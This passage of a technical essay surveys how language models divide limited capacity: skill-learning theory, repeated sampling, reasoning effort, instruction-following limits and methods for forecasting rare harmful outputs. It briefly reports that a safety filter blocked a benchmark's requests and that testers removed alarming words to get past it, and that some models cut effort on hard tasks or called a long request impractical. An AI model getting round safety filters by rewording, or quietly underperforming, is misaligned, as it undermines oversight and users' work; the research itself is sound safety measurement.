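In 2026, AI models proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. These proofs don't necessarily refute the view that training only raises the probability of answers a model could already produce, because an earlier version of the same model might also find a new proof if it had enough attempts.

The two sides can both be partly right. Suppose a proof needs 30 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.5^30, or about one in a billion, so even 1,024 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.95^30, or 21%. Each correct step was already common in the original model's output, but no realistic number of attempts was likely to produce the complete proof.

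Given the new proofs, it isn't safe to assume that current models share the limits of the smaller ones Yue and colleagues tested. The proofs don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the models also had earlier training and could reason at length at run time. To measure this, researchers would have to test the version of each model from before reinforcement learning on the same problems with the same budget.

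### Learning the most useful skills first

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an earlier theory of how a network divides its limited capacity between common and rare skills. It proposes that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, which the network learns in order of how often they are needed in its training data. That frequency falls as a power law from the most common skill to the rarest.

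Suppose the frequency of skill i is proportional to i^−(α + 1), and each missing skill adds the same prediction error whenever a text calls for it. After the network has learned the first n skills, the remaining avoidable error is proportional to the total frequency of the others:

Σ_(i>n) i^−(α + 1) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ x^−(α + 1) dx = n^−α/α.

If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its size N, its avoidable error falls as N^−α. This agrees with the observation that larger models improve along a power law. Ten times the capacity cuts the avoidable error to about a tenth when α = 1, but halving it takes about 1,000 times the capacity when α = 0.1, because the rare skills together matter much more.

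The exponent for training time is different. If every skill takes the same number of relevant examples to learn, the time needed to learn skill n grows as n^(α + 1). After S training steps, the network has learned a number of skills proportional to S^(1/(α + 1)), and its error falls as S^(−α/(α + 1)).

This order resembles Koopman's rule with frequency in place of weight. Ordinary training measures errors in predicting text and doesn't separately measure the stakes. If a skill prevents a serious accident but few texts require it, the network learns it late or not at all. Developers can add examples of that skill so that the network learns it earlier, but a network already at capacity will then have to leave out another skill.

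The theory has held up only in part. Michaud and colleagues automatically grouped a language model's predictions into skills and found that the skills' frequencies roughly matched the expected power law, though they call this result tentative. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) offers a related account of sudden gains in ability that doesn't assume a power law. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the quantization model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how quickly error falls with training time.

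That suggests networks may learn rare skills sooner than the theory predicts. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another and, with some common training methods, each takes about the same time. With α = 1, the quantization model implies that a network needs 10,000 times as long to reach the hundredth skill as the first, compared with 100 times as long in the Domino model.

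## Large models at run time: dividing samples, reasoning and instructions

Once training ends, a language model stops learning from its attempts, but its users and developers still have limited budgets to divide. Users can sample several answers to a question or let the model reason longer before it answers. Developers can add rules to its instructions, although all the rules must shape the same answer. Developers also have to estimate how often a model will produce a rare bad output from a limited number of test samples.

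### Sampling the same question again

In repeated sampling, the model answers a question several times, and a checker, such as a program that runs code or verifies a proof, picks an answer that works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an extra attempt after n others raises the chance of success by p(1 − p)^n. As in Koopman's rule, the best way to divide attempts among questions is to make this increase about the same for every question that receives any.

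Suppose a model has 160 attempts for twenty questions. Each attempt succeeds 50% of the time on the ten easy questions and 5% of the time on the ten hard ones. The table shows the average number of questions solved.

| Division of attempts | Easy questions solved | Hard questions solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for every question | 9.96 | 3.37 | 13.3 |
| 5 for each easy question, 11 for each hard one | 9.69 | 4.31 | 14.0 |
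| Up to 23 for every question, stopping at the first correct answer | 10.00 | 6.93 | 16.9 |

Moving three attempts from each easy question to a hard one loses about 0.3 of a solution on the easy questions and gains about 0.9 on the hard ones. Stopping as soon as the checker accepts an answer works much better and needs no estimate of difficulty. An easy question then takes two attempts on average, which leaves most of its share for the hard ones, and the whole set uses about 158 attempts on average. However, the attempts on each question must run one after another, and the checker has to be reliable. If the model instead takes a majority vote among its answers, more attempts can lower accuracy. For example, when the right answer appears 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer appears 40% of the time, a larger vote is more likely to pick the wrong one.

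Dividing attempts by estimated difficulty works badly when the estimates are wrong. A hard question misclassified as easy gets five attempts, and its chance of being solved falls from 43% to 23%. Misclassifying a question as impossible is worse. If every question gets four attempts and those with no correct answer are then dropped, 81% of the hard questions are lost, and the other 80 attempts go to questions that are already solved. The total solved is 11.2, which is lower than with equal shares. Even a long run of failures doesn't prove that a question is impossible. If half the unsolved questions have a 5% success rate and the other half are impossible, a question that has failed 20 times still has a 26% chance of being solvable.

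Real attempts also tend to repeat the same mistakes. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave models short writing tasks with up to 12 rules and counted a response as a success only if it followed all of them. For three models, Vasileva also sampled five responses per task and kept the best. This raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54. The five responses nearly always differed in wording, but when one failed a task, the others usually failed it too.

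An average success rate doesn't show how success varies between tasks. For a model that succeeds on 20% of tasks, five attempts at each would raise the rate to 67% if every task had the same 20% chance, but wouldn't raise it at all if the model always succeeded on a fifth of the tasks and never on the rest. A scheme that assumes independent attempts will therefore allocate too many to tasks the model has already failed several times.

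### Reasoning for longer

A model can also put its computation into one long attempt. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report containing a list of required words. They ran OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at medium and high reasoning effort. The table shows the share of the required words that o3 included and its average response time.

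| Required words | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.2% in 20 seconds | 99.6% in 68 seconds |
| 100 | 98.4% in 30 seconds | 98.2% in 100 seconds |
| 250 | 91.8% in 66 seconds | 97.8% in 220 seconds |
| 500 | 51.6% in 26 seconds | 62.8% in 158 seconds |

With 50 or 100 words, high effort more than tripled the time for almost no benefit. For one report at each of the first three lengths, high effort throughout would take 388 seconds and include an average of 98.5% of the words. Using high effort only for the 250-word list would take 270 seconds and give the same average. Here, giving more computation to the harder task works better than treating all tasks alike. The gain at 250 words is uncertain, because each figure comes from five runs and the medium-effort results varied widely. Deciding where to use high effort is also easier here because anyone can count the words on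 a list in advance, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics question may not be obvious until the model has tried it.

The models did not reliably divide their own effort this way. At medium effort, o3 spent less time on 500 words than on 100. A smaller model, o4-mini, spent 436 seconds on 250 words and included 87% of them, but spent 29 seconds on 500 words and included 34%. Response time is a rough measure of reasoning, but these figures suggest that the models cut their effort on the hardest lists.

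Reasoning can also use up the space for the answer. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026) repeats the word-list test with newer models and much longer lists. With more than 5,000 required words, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

### Tree search with a language model

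A planner can also search over the steps of a plan instead of sampling whole answers. *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) uses a language model to propose several next actions and rate each one in words, from "Impossible" to "Almost Certain". The program converts these ratings into numbers that guide Monte Carlo tree search, so an action rated "Impossible" gets a low prior. A separate simulator works out the result of each action, and the reward for a finished plan is 100 minus its cost.

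Zhang and Liu tested the method on puzzles with up to five blocks, in which some moves cost more than others. When the cost limit equalled the cost of the cheapest plan, GPT-4.1 alone solved 2% of the six-step puzzles, and GPT-4.1 with search solved 71%. The next table shows the results with no cost limit. The cost score is the lowest possible cost divided by the cost of the plan found, so 1 is perfect.

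| Steps needed | Solved, model alone | Solved, with search | Cost score, model alone | Cost score, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 96% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 34% | 44% | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 36% | 4% | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The search found lower-cost plans when it found any, but on the longest puzzles it usually found none. Its cost score for 12 steps is based on about two solved puzzles out of 46. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, solved 95% of those puzzles without search, with a cost score of 0.86. Zhang and Liu did not vary the search budget, so we can't tell from their results whether more search would have produced lower-cost plans or solved more of the long puzzles.

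### Adding a rule to the prompt

A language model in a commercial product usually works from a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer. If the model mishandles some case, the developer can add a rule without further training, but the model then has to satisfy the new rule and all the old ones in the same answer. Some rules, such as a word limit, apply to the whole answer, so the model has to follow them while it works on everything else.

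Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested how models handle an increasing number of instructions. They collected 500 business terms from company filings and told 20 models to write reports that included between 10 and 500 of them, each as an exact word. A program checked the reports, so the scoring required no judgement. They ran each list length five times, with words of similar overall difficulty.

When the list had ten words, every model included at least 92% of them. With 500 words, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9%, and the worst included 6.7%. An important difference between the models appears when these percentages are multiplied by the length of the list to give the number of listed words in each report.

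| Model | 50 required | 100 required | 250 required | 500 required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 98 | 212 | 345 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 95 | 185 | 245 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 49 | 56 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39 | 43 | 42 | 43 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 40 words whether the list had 50 or 500, as it would with a fixed budget. Each extra word it included took the place of another. When Gemini 2.5 Pro's list grew from 250 words to 500, it included 133 more, but the chance of including any particular word fell from 85% to 69%. At those rates, it would include about 40 fewer of the first 250 words and about 172 of the new ones.

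Most failures were complete omissions. With 500 words on the list, Llama 4 Scout left a word out 35 times as often as it used a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability". Position on the list mattered most at around 150 to 200 words, where models were more likely to miss words in the last third than in the first. Beyond 300, errors spread more evenly. If a developer patches a moderately long prompt by adding a rule at the end, the model may therefore be more likely to miss that rule than the older ones.

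Most models' reports stayed coherent as the lists of required words grew, so the extra rules did little visible harm to the main task. The exceptions were o3 and o4-mini, which wrote short reports. When given 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so including them all would have meant taking every third word from the list.

### Newer models and harder rules

These limits rose quickly. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, first reran three of the original models and got similar curves. It then found that the leading models of May 2026 included all 500 words, and had to build a 10,000-word vocabulary to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half of 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000, though its share dipped at 4,000, and with very long lists it sometimes stopped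 partway with a message that the request was impractical.

Including a word is an unusually easy rule to follow, though. It takes effect at one point in the text and rarely conflicts with other rules. Vasileva tested 36 types of rule, such as writing an exact number of paragraphs or avoiding a letter, and had a program check each one. The 15 models followed the average rule 43% of the time, but they followed rules that required certain words 80% of the time. Compliance fell twice as fast for rules about structure as for rules about vocabulary when Vasileva added more of them. Given seven rules, even GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, followed all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

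A model can fail to follow every rule without any displacement. If it follows each of eight rules 90% of the time, whatever else the prompt contains, it will follow all eight only 43% of the time. Displacement requires the success rate of each rule to fall as others join it. In Vasileva's data it does, from 72% for a rule on its own to 41% for each of eight. The average rate with k rules closely follows

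72% × 0.922^(k − 1).

By this formula, a model follows an average of 3.26 rules out of eight and 3.54 out of twelve. If the four new rules are followed as often as the original eight, they contribute 1.18 to the new average, while the contribution of the original eight falls from 3.26 to 2.36. That drop cancels about three-quarters of the gain from the new rules.

### Other reasons why models drop rules

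These experiments come closer than any others in this field to measuring displacement by patching, because they give the same model the same kind of task with fewer or more rules. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) makes the comparison stricter by introducing two benchmarks that keep the task description fixed while the number of instructions changes. But the success rate can fall for reasons other than a limited capacity for following rules.

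Some rules contradict each other. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew random sets of up to 20 rules from a pool of 22. Given one rule, three models followed it about 96% of the time. Given 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of the rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. However, the pool contained 15 pairs of rules that no text could satisfy together, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. A random set of 20 contains about 12 of these pairs on average. The rule to write in JSON, a strict data format, is incompatible with nine others, so a model that obeys it will break about eight other rules in a typical set of 20. Adding one rule can therefore greatly reduce the number of other rules a model follows without using up any of its budget.

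Vasileva excluded impossible combinations, and the success rate still fell, so contradictions aren't the whole explanation. Failures to follow different rules in the same response were nearly independent, which Vasileva takes as evidence against interference between pairs of rules. But Vasileva compared prompts with the same number of rules, which can't rule out a general load that lowers the success of every rule together. Even compatible rules leave fewer acceptable texts to choose from, which makes the task harder for people as well as models.

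Longer prompts can make models follow fewer rules, even when no rules are added. When Anand and Chattaraj padded a 20-rule prompt with additional text, the share of rules Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed fell from 63% to 49%, although the other two models did slightly better. With a larger output allowance, the number of rules DeepSeek V4 Pro could follow together at least half the time rose from two to four. Other failures are refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's safety filter blocked many of Arize's requests, so Arize had to remove alarming words from its vocabulary.

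Some successes on the word lists may also be accidental, since any business report will contain a few common business terms. If 5% of the words would have appeared anyway, 25 of the 43 that Claude 3.5 Haiku included from the longest list appeared by chance, and the number it included on purpose fell as the list grew.

A cleaner experiment would measure how often a model follows each of ten fixed rules, then add an eleventh that is compatible with all of them. A control prompt would replace the eleventh rule with text of the same length that contains no rule. If the model followed the first ten rules less often with the eleventh rule than with the control text, that would be good evidence of displacement.

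Rewriting the rules can recover some of the loss. Anand and Chattaraj had a model group the rules, merge those that overlapped and state which took priority when rules conflicted. With sets of eight to 20 rules, this raised the share that GPT-5-mini followed by 11 percentage points and the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed by 3.3 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear change. A merged rule covers several cases, like the shared detour for the hospital robot's two doors. Vasileva found that asking models to plan before writing did not help.

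### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

Adding rules and comparing responses works for failures that occur often enough to show up in a test. A widely used model may answer billions of requests a day, so an output too rare to appear in a test of 1,000 questions could still occur many times after release.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks from outputs that never appear in the test. For each test question, the researchers calculate the probability of a specific bad answer from the probabilities of its tokens, so the model doesn't have to write it. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of questions increases.

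Let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = Cn^(−s),

where C and s are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Every tenfold increase in n then multiplies the logarithm of Q by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of questions have a probability of at least 10^−12 of producing the bad answer, and the top 0.1% have at least 10^−9. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 12 to 9. It should shrink by a quarter again, to 6.75, for the most dangerous question in 10,000, and to about 5.06 for the most dangerous in 100,000. That last question would produce the bad answer about once in 115,000 attempts, or more than 8,000 times as often as the worst 0.1% threshold in the test suggests.

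Jones and colleagues tested the method on harmful instructions, using 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell-shaped curve to all the test results, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while the new one did so 34% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

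The combined risk across all questions matters as well as the highest risk from any one. If a million questions each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one bad answer, even though no single question looks dangerous. The researchers also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

The forecasts can also guide how a developer spends a fixed testing budget. To find the highest-risk question, the developer could generate many test questions with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better model in 63% of 223 comparisons, while always picking the more common winner would have been right 54% of the time. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts therefore helped, but only modestly when the options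 were close.

Because the method relies on ten values, one unusual question can shift the forecast a lot. It also assumes that questions after release resemble those in the test, which may not hold if users change what they ask or deliberately look for weaknesses. The largest deployments in the experiments had 500,000 questions, far fewer than a popular model receives. Most forecasts were for one exact wording of the bad answer, and the total probability of all harmful wordings would be higher and take much more computation to measure.

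### Estimating an event without finding an example

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues start from test questions with some measurable chance of a bad output. The Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate risks even when nobody can find such a question. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI engineering assistant that receives project descriptions and suggests actions. A second program, the catastrophe detector, flags any action that would cause large-scale harm. The goal is to estimate the probability that a random project description leads to such an action, even if none appears in billions of samples.

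The proposed approach looks for the internal conditions that would produce a catastrophe. Suppose the detector responds only when 20 features of the network are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that the detector responds is 0.01^20, or 10^−40. But if a single cause activates all 20, just as one blizzard blocked both of the skier's roads, the probability is 1%.

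One version of the approach models the inputs with a bell-shaped distribution, then approximates the distribution of each layer of the network in turn. This can miss dependencies between layers. In the Center's example, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and the next computes it again and checks whether the two answers match. They always match, but the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

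In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several estimation methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. They picked single tokens that the models produced with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually not produce the token even once. Two methods used importance sampling, favouring inputs that seemed likely to produce the token.

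The other two methods extrapolated from the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The better one split each sample's activity into two parts and recombined them across samples, so 10,000 samples gave 100 million combinations. This could reveal a rare output that no sample had produced, if the two parts were nearly independent. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports that both kinds of method beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did best.

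The Center still sees a use for extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the event. With a scrambling function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet it is easy to estimate that output's probability by treating all outputs as equally likely. The experiments were also much simpler than real use. Every input consisted of independently chosen tokens, and developers could block a single unwanted token with a filter, whereas a harmful plan may be thousands of tokens long.

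Angell, Singhal and colleagues have since extended importance sampling to complete responses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. The post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* reports that this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and it describes a newer method that did significantly better.

The Center's own research moved towards simpler networks. *ARC progress update* (Eric, 2025) describes the new goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding what a network will output. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success on wide networks with random, untrained weights, which are still far from the models people use.

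An estimate of this kind could also serve as a training signal, teaching a model to avoid a catastrophe that nobody has observed and that never appears in its training examples. The Center notes that this might take up some of the network's capacity and weaken its other abilities.
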